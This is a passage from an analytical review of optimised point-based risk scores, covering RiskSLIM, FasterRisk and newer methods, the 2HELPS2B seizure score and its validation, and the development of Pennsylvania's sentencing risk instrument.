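| E-mail is spam | 57 | 0.349 | 27.8% | 30% |

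The last column shows that a small gap can still matter. Giving every released prisoner a 59% risk of rearrest produces a loss of 0.677, and the card lowered this only to 0.609. With a gap of 3.9%, a card with a loss of 0.585 could still exist, and it would increase the improvement by about a third. By this measure the rearrest result is less certain than the spam result, although its gap is one seventh the size.

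A gap is also only an upper limit on how far a card falls short of the best possible one. The spam card may be the best possible, but the solver could not prove it in time. Part of the income card's gap was a real shortfall, because the step-by-step method found a slightly better card.

The solver finished on the mushroom data, which had the most candidates, so the number of candidates does not explain the pattern. Poisonous mushrooms are easy to recognise (a foul smell is nearly enough), so once the solver finds good cards, it can quickly rule out bad ones. The spam data contain continuous measurements such as word frequencies, which make the search harder. Items that carry almost the same information also make it harder, because many different cards then have nearly equal losses and the solver has to examine them all.

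Developers can use the lower bound to check scores that they built in some other way. The bound of 0.585 applies to every rearrest card within the same limits. The unit-weight card had a loss of 0.703, so between 13% and 17% of its loss was avoidable. An agency with an ad hoc score and the original records could check its score in the same way, without adopting the solver's card. If the score's loss is close to the bound but its predictions are still poor, the cause is the limits or the data, and better rounding would not help.

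### FasterRisk

RiskSLIM can be slow. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) gave it 15 minutes per card. It finished on the breast data but ran out of time for cards with more than four items on the income data, more than two on reoffending records from the COMPAS dataset, and more than one on a set of credit applications. When time runs out, the solver still returns a card and a gap, but it hasn't proved that the card is the best.

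FasterRisk, which usually finishes within minutes, divides the work into three stages:

1. It builds a regression with decimal coefficients by adding one item at a time. At each size it keeps the ten best models and extends all of them, a technique called beam search. This makes it less likely than ordinary stepwise selection to lose a good combination early.
2. It swaps single items in the best model for others and keeps the models whose loss is at most 30% higher. The result is a pool of different models that predict about equally well.
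3. It multiplies the coefficients of each model by up to 20 different constants. For each constant it rounds the coefficients up or down one at a time, choosing each step to keep the loss low, and it retains the constant that gives the best card.

The card's risk column then divides the total by the constant, which avoids the damage to calibration that careless rescaling causes.

The guarantee concerns the third stage. Let $w$ be the decimal coefficients and $w^{+}$ the rounded ones, let $u_j$ be the fractional part of coefficient $j$, and let $\ell_i$ be a number between 0 and 1 that limits how fast person $i$'s loss can change during rounding. Liu and colleagues prove that the average loss per person obeys

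$$V(w^{+}) - V(w) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}(\ell_i x_{ij})^2\,u_j(1-u_j)}.$$

The factor $u_j(1-u_j)$ is zero for a whole coefficient and largest for one halfway between two whole numbers. Suppose everybody has the intercept and two items, every $\ell_i$ is 0.3, and all coefficients lie halfway. The bound is then 0.26, which is weak when typical losses are between 0.3 and 0.6. A multiplier of 5 shrinks it to about 0.05, because the formula divides the data by the multiplier.

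This bounds the first bracket in the formula at the start of the section. The second remains unknown, because the decimal model comes from beam search and may contain the wrong items. FasterRisk therefore provides no proof that its card is the best, and no limit on how far from the best it might be.

FasterRisk nevertheless ranked people better than RiskSLIM in tests by Liu and colleagues, even when they let RiskSLIM run for an hour. They attribute this mainly to the multipliers. Each point multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a RiskSLIM card, but by only about 1.36 on one of FasterRisk's cards for the breast data, so five items can express much finer differences in risk. RiskSLIM's proof that a card is the best covers only cards with its own multiplier, and the cards that did better here used other multipliers. A developer could run the exact solver separately for several multipliers, but each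 run would be as slow as the first.

The pool also gives doctors a choice of cards. On one split of the breast data, two cards had test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One counted an oval shape as a sign that the mass was harmless, and the other used a second age threshold instead. Doctors could choose the one that made more sense to them and lose almost no accuracy.

### Methods from 2026

In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) build a card from rules with a single threshold, such as "aged 60 or over". Their program finds the rule that best corrects the current errors, adds a fraction of that correction to the score, and repeats this hundreds of times. For yes-or-no outcomes, each round reduces the logistic loss. The program then merges identical rules by adding up their points. The points are decimals. In a card for heart failure, for example, smoking adds 1.1 and poor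 pumping by the left side of the heart adds 1.9.

Georgantas and Richiardi prove nothing about how far their cards are from the best card. They compared their method with AutoScore, a program that bands the measurements and converts regression weights to points, on 50 random splits of each dataset. For the four yes-or-no outcomes, their cards had AUCs 0.002 to 0.023 higher than AutoScore's and used 17 rules on average instead of 41. The 50 splits reuse the same people, so the reported significance tests make the differences look more certain than they are. Ordinary logistic regression had a higher AUC than their cards on three of the four outcomes. A doctor also could not add up a card with 17 rules and decimal points from memory.

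Users want good decisions, and logistic loss is itself only a proxy for them. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) therefore maximises a weighted sum of net benefits at several risk thresholds, minus a penalty for each item. The method chooses the points together with the total that corresponds to each threshold, much as Ganjkhanloo and colleagues do for risk categories.

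An exact solver can handle this problem, and if it runs to the end, no other card within the limits has a higher value on the training records than the one it returns. But it needs a yes-or-no variable for every person at every threshold. In one of Chi and Birbil's examples, 150,000 borrowers and ten thresholds require 1.5 million variables. RiskSLIM would need a few dozen, regardless of the number of borrowers. For large datasets, Chi and Birbil instead use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse card to escape a dead end, but this method provides no lower bound.

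They prove that a high total net benefit ensures that the AUC, computed at the same thresholds, is above a certain level, but that a high AUC does not guarantee any level of net benefit. They also prove that developers can calibrate a card on the training data without lowering its net benefit. Suppose a card states risks between 10% and 20% for a group, but 25% of its members have the event. Doctors who treat only at risks of 20% or more leave the group untreated, although treating it would do more good than harm. Raising the stated risk to 25% corrects both the calibration and the decision. The calibration may be worse in new people, as with any table of observed risks.

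Chi and Birbil tested the method on eight public datasets and a large credit dataset. They report high net benefit, with ranking and calibration comparable to those of RiskSLIM, logistic regression and other methods. Their example card for borrowers shows that a developer gives up detail between thresholds. With thresholds at 10%, 20% and so on, the card assigns a risk of 2.8% to every borrower with 9 points or fewer and 14.0% to those with 10 points. A lender who wanted to refuse loans at a risk of 5% could not tell from the card which score to use as the cutoff.

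Points can also be chosen to maximise AUC. In *Learning Interpretable Point-Based Clinical Risk Scores via Direct Optimization*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) search for non-negative whole-number points that do this. The basic version starts every item at zero points and repeatedly makes the single-item change that raises AUC most, stopping when no change raises it. A "look-ahead" version runs the basic search to its end from each possible next step and chooses the step that leads to the highest final AUC.

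Cui and colleagues state that both searches can stop at a card that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In a simulated case designed to mislead the basic search, that search reached an AUC of 0.64 to 0.65 on new data, and look-ahead reached 0.66 to 0.68. Neither version computes an upper limit on the AUC, so we don't know how much a better search would have improved on these results.

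They also built cards to predict death within 180 days of a hospital admission, using the records of 24,373 patients over 65 and testing on another 16,249. The results were:

| Method | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|
| Look-ahead search | 0.70 |
| Basic search | 0.69 |
| Charlson index (an established score for other illnesses) | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression, rescaled and rounded | 0.50 |

The last figure is probably a poor measure of rounding as developers practise it. Cui and colleagues did not allow negative points, so the scale had to be coarse enough to round every negative coefficient to zero. One strongly negative coefficient can then cause all the positive ones to round to zero too, and a card with no points has an AUC of exactly 0.50. A developer would have removed that item and fitted the regression again. The gain over the Charlson index is more informative, although the new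 cards had the advantage of training on the same kind of patients and the same outcome.

*Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) also works toward an exact approach to ranking, replacing the AUC with a related measure that suits the kind of solver RiskSLIM uses.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate of optimality covers one objective, one set of records and one set of acceptable cards. On the breast data, the solver proved that its card had the lowest possible logistic loss on the training records. This proof did not rule out another card ranking the held-back patients better, and the card from rescaled rounding did so by a slight margin.

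The proof also applies only to the data as the developers prepared it. Ustun and Rudin turned categories and some continuous measurements into yes-or-no variables before running the solver. In the pelvic pain study, even a perfect solver could not have recovered the accuracy lost by cutting the measurements, and its certificate would still have shown a gap of zero. The same applies to accuracy lost because nobody recorded a risk factor.

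The solver also cannot detect wrong labels. On arrest records, it finds the best card for predicting arrests, however poorly arrests reflect crime. On the pneumonia records described earlier, it could well subtract a point for asthma. A developer who knows about such a problem can forbid negative points for that condition.

Nor does a certificate make the individual points stable, since another sample of the same patients might have a different best card.

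Performance on new people needs a separate argument, and here the simplicity of the cards helps. Suppose the developers use a card to sort people into those above and below a 50% risk, and count the share it sorts wrongly. If the records are a random sample of $n$ people and there are $N$ acceptable cards, a standard result in statistics states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of those cards satisfies

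$$\lvert \text{error in the sample} - \text{error in the population} \rvert \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of cards, even a huge number of cards raises it only modestly. With 35 trillion cards, 22,530 prisoners and a $\delta$ of 5%, the two error rates differ by at most 2.8 percentage points. The breast data have far fewer acceptable cards, about 42 billion, but only 961 patients, so the limit is 12 points. Ustun and Rudin prove a similar bound for logistic loss, though they use it to speed up the solver by testing cards on a subsample. That bound is looser because a single confident mistake can produce a large loss. Chi and Birbil derive a similar bound for net benefit.

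These are worst-case limits, and cross-validation usually gives a more precise estimate. But overfitting is a real danger in small samples. Cui and colleagues give an approximate formula for the AUC that a search would reach on the training data if no factor were related to the outcome. With 20 such factors, each worth 0 or 1 point, and 200 patients, half of whom had the event, the best card would have a training AUC of about 0.65. Even if an exact solver proved that no card did better on those data, the card would predict no better than chance on new patients. With 20,000 patients, the training AUC falls to about 0.52.

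All of these results assume that the new people come from the same population as the records, so neither the certificate nor the bound covers a hospital or county with a different population.

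## Fitting a score to practical requirements by trial and error

In Ustun and Rudin's benchmark, a card was acceptable if it had at most five items and small whole-number points. Doctors often want more than that, and each extra requirement makes an acceptable card harder to find by trial and error. When Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of Wisconsin Hospital on a score for seizures in intensive care, the score had to meet a long list of requirements.

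Patients with brain injuries often have seizures that show no visible signs but can permanently damage the brain. Doctors find them with continuous EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Hospitals have a limited number of monitors, so a score that identifies low-risk patients can free equipment for others. Doctors also choose treatments based on the predicted risk, so the score had to be well calibrated.

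The data were 5,427 EEG recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 variables describing the recordings and the patients' medical histories. In 12.5% of cases, the patient had a seizure in the next 24 hours. Rudin and Ustun's *Optimized Scoring Systems* reports the same number of recordings but names only three hospitals, and says the recordings took three years to collect.

The project first produced a six-item score called 2HELPS2B, published in 2017, with an AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error of 2.7%. To use it, a doctor may have to check an EEG for many different patterns. The doctors therefore asked for a simpler card that followed these rules:

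- It has at most four items.
- No item contradicts medical knowledge. An earlier seizure, for example, cannot lower the risk.
- No two items duplicate each other, as "male" and "female" would.
- Items refer to specific EEG patterns or to "any pattern", but not both.
- The frequency of a pattern appears either as a number or as yes-or-no thresholds, with at most two thresholds per pattern.

Written out in full, the last three rules became 24 separate restrictions on which variables could appear together.

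### Building the rules into the search

An exact solver can take such rules as inequalities. Let $z_j$ be 1 if item $j$ is on the card and 0 if it is not, and let $\lambda_j$ be its points. Three of the rules are then

$$\sum_j z_j \le 4, \qquad z_{\text{male}} + z_{\text{female}} \le 1, \qquad \lambda_{\text{earlier seizure}} \ge 0.$$

The solver searches only among cards that satisfy all the inequalities. With the doctors' rules included, RiskSLIM found a card in at most 20 minutes and proved that no other acceptable card had a lower training loss.

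| Item | 2HELPS2B | Four-item card |
|---|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 | 2 |
| Discharges repeating regularly on one side of the brain | 1 (shared with two similar patterns) | 2 |
| Earlier seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Isolated epileptiform discharges (spikes or sharp waves) | 1 | 1 |
| Any pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | – |
| Fast or sharp activity on top of another pattern | 1 | – |

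Both cards give about the same risk at each total: 5% at 0 points, 12% at 1, 27% at 2, 50% at 3 and so on. On the four-item card, a doctor can restate "2 points or more" as a simple rule: the patient has brief rhythmic discharges, or regular one-sided discharges, or both an earlier seizure and isolated discharges.

In their preprint, Ustun and Rudin suggest a further refinement, in which the solver penalizes each item according to how hard it is for a doctor to check.

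### Generating cards and discarding them

Penalised regression has no way to express most of these rules. Its two settings control the type and strength of the penalty, and neither can specify "male or female, but not both". A developer has to produce many cards and check them afterwards:

1. Fit regressions with 11 mixtures of two penalties and 100 strengths of each mixture, or 1,100 settings in all.
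2. Round the coefficients of each regression to whole-number points.
3. Discard every card that breaks a rule.
4. Keep the remaining card with the best AUC in cross-validation.

The traditional methods (plain rounding, rescaled rounding and unit weights) convert only one regression into a score. In the seizure project, all three produced cards that broke at least one rule. Even when Ustun and Rudin enforced only the limit on items and the rule about medical knowledge, the best AUC from these methods was 0.761 and the lowest calibration error was 7.0%, from two different cards.

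The generate-and-discard approach found acceptable cards. The preprint gives results for six versions of it. "Adjusted" means the program changed the points after rounding to reduce the logistic loss, and "one at a time" means it rounded the coefficients in sequence, checking the loss at each step.

| Method | Settings that met every rule | CAL | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 20% | 5.3% | 0.740 |
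| Plain rounding, adjusted | 20% | 3.0% | 0.745 |
| Rescaled rounding | 2% | 12.2% | 0.736 |
| Rescaled rounding, adjusted | 5% | 6.2% | 0.731 |
| Rounding one at a time | 4% | 4.2% | 0.738 |
| Rounding one at a time, adjusted | 4% | 2.8% | 0.745 |
| Optimised | 100% (one setting) | 2.5% | 0.801 |

Two numbers in the preprint's text do not match its tables. The text gives the best heuristic AUC as 0.754, but the table and the later journal article give 0.745, so 0.754 is evidently a slip. Both versions also give 12% as the share of settings that met all the rules, whereas the percentages in the table range from 2% to 20% and average 9%.

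Most of the cards failed the four-item limit, which at most 22% of settings met. Adjusting the points could also break rules. When done after rescaled rounding, it produced cards that contradicted medical knowledge in 77% of settings.

The doctors noticed a difference between the two scores' reliability diagrams, although the calibration errors were close, at 2.5% and 2.8%. On the heuristic card with the 2.8% error, patients with 3.5 points appeared to have more seizures than patients with 4. The doctors said that such reversals erode trust in a score. The card also required them to estimate how often one pattern occurs, which takes time.

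Rudin and Ustun had a similar experience with a score for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Doctors wanted a card of about five items that made medical sense and raised false alarms for no more than 20% of people without the disorder. Of 975,000 settings for one kind of penalised regression, 1.0% met all three requirements. Decision trees and several other methods never did. An optimised score met them at the first attempt on the data used to fit it, but its false alarm rate in cross-validation was 20.9%. A solver can guarantee the number of items, but a limit on errors may not hold for new patients.

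### Why the count reaches 33,000

When a developer tries many cards and keeps the one with the highest estimated performance, that estimate is usually too high. Suppose 20 cards all have a true AUC of 0.75, and cross-validation estimates each AUC with an independent error, typically 0.02. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.79 on average. The extra 0.04 is due to chance, so a developer who reports 0.79 overstates the card's accuracy.

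Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole choice within each round of testing. The developer divides the records into five parts and holds one back. On the other four, the developer runs a complete five-fold cross-validation of all 1,100 settings, chooses the best one, and only then tests it on the part held back. The developer repeats this for each of the other four parts.

For each part held back, every setting needs five fits for the inner cross-validation and one on the full four fifths. The total is

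$$1{,}100 \times 5 \times (5+1) = 33{,}000 \text{ models.}$$

That doesn't include the final card, which is fitted to all the records. Ustun and Rudin's direct method has no settings to choose, so it needs six fits, five for testing and one for the final card.

Even fitting 33,000 models does not guarantee an acceptable scorecard. A setting may produce acceptable scorecards on every subset of the records but produce one that violates a requirement when the developer fits the model to all the records.

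### Blaming the rules for the method's failure

The larger problem arises when the best surviving card performs poorly, since either the rules or the method could be to blame. The seizure project shows how misleading such a card can be:

| Model | Items | Logistic loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without the doctors' rules | 29 | 0.272 | 0.844 |
| Best heuristic card (lowest loss) | 2 | 0.308 | 0.745 |
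| Optimised card | 4 | 0.293 | 0.801 |

The AUC fell by 0.099 between the first two models, but the optimised card follows the same rules and its AUC is only 0.043 below that of the regression. More than half of the fall therefore came from the method, though a team that had only the first two models might blame its rules for all of it. For logistic loss, which the certificate covers, the method accounted for 0.015 of the total increase of 0.036.

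Such a team could mistakenly give up a sound requirement, for example by accepting a fifth item that takes doctors longer to check, even though the heuristic card used only two of the four items allowed. Or, if the hospital insisted on an AUC of at least 0.80, the team could mistakenly abandon the project when an acceptable card existed.

A penalised regression with decimal coefficients and at most four items had an AUC of only 0.742 and a loss of 0.325, so rounding was not the main problem. An unpenalised regression on the optimised card's four items would have fitted at least as well as the card, with a loss of 0.293 or less. The penalised regression therefore chose worse items, shrank their coefficients too far, or both.

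This suggests a simpler remedy than an exact solver. A computer could fit an ordinary regression to every set of four variables, skipping sets that break a rule. There are about 2.2 million ways to choose four variables from 87, so at a hundredth of a second each, this would take about six hours. Ustun and Rudin did not test this approach. They showed that one family of heuristics did badly, but a more thorough search might have done much better.

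The size of the gap is also uncertain. Over the five rounds of cross-validation, AUC ranged from 0.758 to 0.841 for the optimised method and from 0.713 to 0.805 for the adjusted one-at-a-time method. Still, the average difference of 0.056 is more than twice the largest difference between the optimised cards and the careful step-by-step method in the benchmark, where the rules were much looser. That fits Ustun and Rudin's argument that heuristics perform worst when there are many requirements, although the evidence comes from only one project.

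With a certificate, a team no longer has to doubt the method, so it can compare certified cards built under different rules to see how much each rule reduces performance. The team also needs to check that each card does about as well on new records as on the training data. The optimised seizure card did, with an AUC of 0.806 on the training data and 0.801 in cross-validation.

The doctors used this kind of comparison to decide between four items and five. The best five-item card had an AUC of 0.816, which was 0.015 higher than the four-item card's, but its calibration error was 3.4% rather than 2.5%. Its extra item was whether any pattern reached 2 per second, which could mean checking every pattern on the recording. The doctors decided that the small gain in AUC was not worth the time. The gain may not have been real, given how much the AUC varied between rounds.

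### What happened to 2HELPS2B

Developers built the six-item score with RiskSLIM instead of an ad hoc pipeline, and it later came into wider use. Its later history shows which questions remain even without such a pipeline.

Aaron Struck, the neurologist who led the clinical study, told The Hospitalist that the original data did not show how much EEG a doctor needs to calculate the score, because the recordings varied in length. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) then tested the score in an independent group of patients, and *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* (Moffet, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) examined it in people with brain injuries. Doctors now calculate the score from the first hour of EEG. The recommended length of monitoring is 1 hour for 0 points, 12 hours for 1 point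 and at least 24 hours for 2 or more.

It has become less clear what period the stated risks cover. Ustun and Rudin fitted the score to seizures in the next 24 hours. An online calculator, QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, gives the same percentages for the next 72 hours. Both can be right only if nearly all the seizures within 72 hours happen on the first day.

Hospitals also disagree about the cut point. A score of 2 points counts as high risk in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) but as low risk in a Texas hospital system, although the stated risk is 27% in both.

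Hsiao and colleagues applied the score to 670 routine EEGs, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long, at a hospital in Taiwan. Among recordings with 1 point, 12.0% were followed by a clinical seizure within 24 hours, which matches the stated risk. All five recordings with 4 points or more were also followed by one. However, in all 295 recordings with a history of seizures, the patient had a clinical seizure during the same hospital stay. The point for an earlier seizure may therefore partly reflect the same illness that the score was meant to predict.

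The Texas study measured what happened when doctors began to use the score. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, added it to EEG reports at three sites in January 2025, together with the recommended length of monitoring. They compared patients with 0 to 2 points in the two months before and the four months after:

| Points | Recommended | Average before | Average after |
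|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 1 | 12 hours | 27.6 hours | 22.0 hours |
| 2 | 24 hours | 30.8 hours | 26.0 hours |

Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5% reduction, short of their 30% goal. That figure matches a comparison between December, the month with the longest monitoring before the change, and February, the month with the shortest after it. Across all the patients in the table, average monitoring time fell from 26.6 to 22.6 hours, or 15%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the fall.

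Doctors still monitored patients with 0 points for 16 hours instead of one hour. Many of the longest recordings came from cardiac arrest survivors, for whom doctors may use EEG to judge the chances of recovery. QxMD advises against using the score for these patients.

None of the 101 patients with 0 to 2 points after the change had a recorded seizure, although the stated risks imply about 17. All 18 adults who had seizures scored above 2. That is surprising for a score whose AUC was 0.819 in development. Doctors entered the score at the end of the report on the first stretch of EEG, so some may already have seen a seizure when they calculated it. The result is reassuring about stopping early but weak evidence about calibration.

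Some doctors have also tried the score on outcomes it was not built to predict. Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues (2026), in *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, studied 33 patients in Ecuador who remained unresponsive after doctors stopped their sedation. Four of the nine with 2 points or more failed to improve, compared with one of the other 24. Roosemberg and colleagues caution that so few cases cannot establish the score's value for this purpose.

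### What the work costs

None of these studies measured the labour or money spent on building or installing the score. Valaparla and colleagues report that, to install theirs, they wrote a template for the electronic record, taught EEG specialists about the score at a departmental meeting and sent them reminders. They did not count the staff hours, and they used monitoring time as a stand-in for cost.

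Rudin and Ustun estimated that a year of screening across the United States with their sleep apnoea score would cost about $1.6 billion, largely for extra sleep tests, and would save $5.9 billion by preventing car accidents. The estimate is rough and leaves out the cost of developing the score. They doubted that a similar estimate for seizures would mean much, because nobody has established what early detection is worth.

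The count of 33,000 models also doesn't measure labour, because a single processor could fit them unattended in about nine hours at one second per model. Six optimised fits would take two hours if each needed the full 20 minutes. Both times are very short compared with the three years of collecting recordings and the two years between the score's publication and its independent validation.

Computing a score takes little effort, and any method still requires the harder work of gathering data and getting doctors to agree. An exact solver may require more work at the start, because someone has to turn each of the doctors' wishes into a precise rule. If the doctors later change their minds, a developer who has stored a pool of scorecards can often check those cards against the new rules without refitting.

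The reply is less convincing about agreement. Doctors cannot sensibly decide whether to give up a requirement unless they know how much it reduces accuracy. In the seizure project, the heuristic cards would have put the loss of accuracy from the rules at more than twice the loss estimated from the optimised card. Such an error could prolong the discussion or lead to a worse decision, but Ustun and Rudin do not report how much of the doctors' time their method saved.

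## Reviewing a score before and after adoption: Pennsylvania's sentencing score and the federal PATTERN tool

Ustun and Rudin's claim that custom pipelines delay scores rests on one example, the score that Pennsylvania's courts use at sentencing. In October 2010 the legislature ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes the state's sentencing guidelines, to adopt such a score. Courts started using it on 1 July 2020, nine years and eight months later. The case is unusually easy to follow because the Commission published its drafts and its replies to critics.

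The mandate for the score, Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* (2019), let judges use it to assess how likely someone was to reoffend, or only to decide whether the court needed a fuller report on that person. Lawmakers hoped to curb the growth of the prison population by giving other punishments to people who posed no threat to public safety, according to the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*.

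### How the Commission built the score

The Commission used the records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, with three years of follow-up. Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* lists the steps of the analysis. The staff

1. tested which factors were related to reoffending when taken one at a time;
2. fitted a logistic regression to see which factors predicted reoffending with the others held constant;
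3. changed the comparison category for factors with several categories, such as type of offence, to check that the differences were real;
4. examined how well the results ranked people, using the curve that underlies the AUC;
5. checked the final score on both the development and the validation samples.

The score runs from 0 to 18 and is based on seven factors: age, gender, number of prior convictions, types of prior offence, type of current offence, multiple current convictions and juvenile record. Factors with a stronger link to reconviction carry more points. People under 21 get 5 points for their age, and people over 49 get none (Pruss, 2023, *Ghosting the Machine*). Men get 1 point for their gender (PublicSource, 2018).

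None of the five steps measures how much worse the points perform than the best possible score built from the same factors. Screening factors one at a time probably did little harm, though, because with so many records even a weak factor would pass.

The regulation bases its table of reconviction rates on the development and validation samples combined. Combining them makes the rates precise but leaves no separate records to test them on, and a table of observed rates always fits the data it came from. The Commission could not tell from these records whether the rates would hold for people sentenced in 2020, about 15 years later.

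### Five proposals

The Commission published five versions before it adopted one.

| Date | Version or decision |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | Preliminary version |
| April 2017 | Second version, based on arrests |
| April 2018 | Ten separate scales, based mainly on rearrest |
| November 2018 | One general scale and one for crimes against a person |
| July 2019 | General scale only, with a higher cut point and no risk labels for judges to see |
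| September 2019 | Adoption by 7 votes to 2 |
| July 2020 | First use in court |

Some changes between versions were technical. When the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published its *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017), its staff were already re-analysing the data to remove arrests that lower courts had dismissed. The public therefore commented on points and rates that the Commission intended to replace.

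The next version, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), had nine scales for reoffending in general, one for each level of seriousness of the current offence. Each scale compared people only with others at the same level and flagged those whose total scores were more than one standard deviation from that level's average. Two people with the same chance of rearrest could therefore get different labels, because one had committed an offence whose perpetrators reoffend more often. By the end of 2018 the Commission had gone back to a single scale for reoffending in general.

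The commission also changed what the score predicts, from rearrest to reconviction. According to Pruss, it was responding to testimony that arrests are a poor measure of crime and partly reflect racial profiling. Such a change requires relabeling every record and refitting the score, and it can greatly alter the base rate. In the 2018 proposal, 11% of people reoffended with a crime against a person. In the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), the figure is slightly under 5%, probably because of the new definition.

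The tenth scale, for crimes against a person, never worked well. The Commission reported in 2018 that the scale's low-risk label was right 96% of the time, but labelling everybody low risk would have been right 89% of the time. The high-risk label produced so many false positives that the Commission dropped that label first, then the whole scale in 2019.

### What it took to answer a question about gender

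Critics asked what would happen if the score left out certain factors, and the staff of the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing answered such questions in separate studies. The commission lists 18 studies from 2010 to 2019. Two from 2015 cover the effect of removing demographic factors, one of them specifically age, gender and county. The seven factors in the later proposals include age and gender but not county.

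Gender came up again in December 2018. Nyssa Taylor of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Pennsylvania argued that a point for men was unconstitutional sex discrimination, as WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018) reported. A staff memo that month found that removing gender had only a marginal effect on accuracy. In 2019 the staff compared three options in more detail:

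| Option | Women at low risk | Women at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| One point for men | 30.5% | 7.9% |
| No points for gender | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| Separate scores for women and men | 9.8% | 17.8% |

Every option classified roughly 16% of men as low risk and 16% as high risk. Removing the point lowered every man's total by one, but the staff also lowered the cut points by one, so all the men stayed in the same category. Women's totals did not change, so the lower cut points moved women with 4 points from low to typical risk and women with 9 points from typical to high.

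In the records, 35% of men and 26% of women reoffended, so a score without gender overstates women's risk compared with men's. Under the alternatives, the share of women placed in the right category fell from 78% to as low as 61%, and the share of women rated high-risk who reoffended fell from 50% to 45%. The Commission kept the point added for men.

The comparison supports the Commission's claim that dropping gender would have hurt women, but the size of the harm depends partly on the cut points, which the staff set one standard deviation above and below the average total. With a separate score for women, that rule labels roughly a sixth of women high risk, however rarely women reoffend. A cut point at the same fixed reconviction rate for both sexes would have labelled fewer women high risk, but none of the staff's three options used one.

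All three options also started the high-risk category at 10 points on the existing scale. In the same proposal the Commission raised that threshold to 12, so the comparison does not show how gender affects the score the Commission adopted. This is a drawback of answering questions one at a time. A developer who refits the points and cut points together for each option can compare complete scores, as the doctors in the seizure project did when they chose between four items and five.

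Taylor's objection would have applied even to a better-fitted score, however, because whether a court may count a defendant's sex against him is a legal question that accuracy does not settle.

### The Carnegie Mellon review

In December 2018 the Commission asked a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University to review the score. The team reported in May 2019 and made four recommendations.

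| Recommendation | Commission's decision |
|---|---|
| Use the general scale only to identify low-risk people | Rejected |
| Drop the scale for crimes against a person | Accepted |
| Start the high-risk category at 12 points instead of 10 | Accepted |
| Remove gender | Rejected |

The students found that the general scale ranked people moderately well and compared favourably with other well-known tools. Their main concern was the high-risk label, because 48% of the people who received it did not reoffend. Only 16% of low-risk people reoffended. The students concluded that the high-risk label was wrong too often to use.

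The 48% error rate for the high-risk label is lower than the 67% that random selection would have produced, since only 33% of all the people in the records reoffended. The high-risk group reoffended about one and a half times as often as average. If the score had given judges a 52% risk for this group, the same result would have been a sign of good calibration. The problem is the label "high risk", which a judge may take to mean that reoffending is nearly certain.

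The Commission defended the score with two other percentages, saying that the score had rated 64% of the people who did not reoffend as low risk and 77% of those who did as high risk. These figures cannot describe the three categories that the Commission proposed. Only about 18% of people were in the low-risk category, and 67% of all people did not reoffend. Even if no one in the low-risk category reoffended, it could contain at most 18/67, or 27%, of those who did not. With high risk starting at 10 points, about 16% of people were in the high-risk category. Since 33% of all people reoffended, that category could contain at most 16/33, or 48%, of those who did.

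The Commission's table shows 22,938 people at low risk, 22,914 at high risk and nobody at typical risk. Either the staff left out the middle category, or they split everyone into two halves for this calculation. In both cases the percentages make the score look better at identifying people who will reoffend than it would be in use.

The staff had two objections to moving the cut point. It would shrink the high-risk group from about 16% of people to just under 5%, so courts would get extra information on far fewer of them. It would also break the one-standard-deviation rule, which the Commission had adopted to avoid a political argument about how many false alarms to accept for each correct warning. The Commission moved the cut point anyway. The rule had never avoided that choice, because any cut point implies some ratio of false alarms to missed cases, even if nobody states it.

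### How much of the delay was technical

Nearly half of the delay came before the first proposal. The Commission's list of work for those four and a half years includes a review of existing tools (2010), a study of factors that predict reoffending (2011), the development of a scale and risk categories (2012), a validation (2013) and a study of juvenile records (2014). This sequence fits Ustun and Rudin's claim fairly well, because a method that chose the factors, points and categories together could have merged several of these studies. How much time it would have saved is unclear, because the dates do not show how much of each year the Commission spent on analysis rather than on obtaining data or waiting for meetings.

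The claim fits the second half less well. By August 2015 the technical work seemed nearly finished, and WITF's *Likelihood of committing more crimes could be included in sentencing in Pa* (2015) reported that sentencing would soon change. In 2018 the Commission again expected to adopt a version, this time on 14 June, but it published two more versions instead.

The Commission had to refit the score several times after 2015. Cleaning the arrest records and deciding what counted as reoffending took longer than the computing, and both have to be done before any fitting, even with an exact solver. An ordinary computer can fit a logistic regression on seven factors to 131,055 records in minutes.

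Procedural steps added more time. By law, the Commission had to wait at least 30 days after publishing each proposal before holding hearings, and it scheduled 19 hearings over the five rounds. After the vote, it set aside six months to train judges and others, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*.

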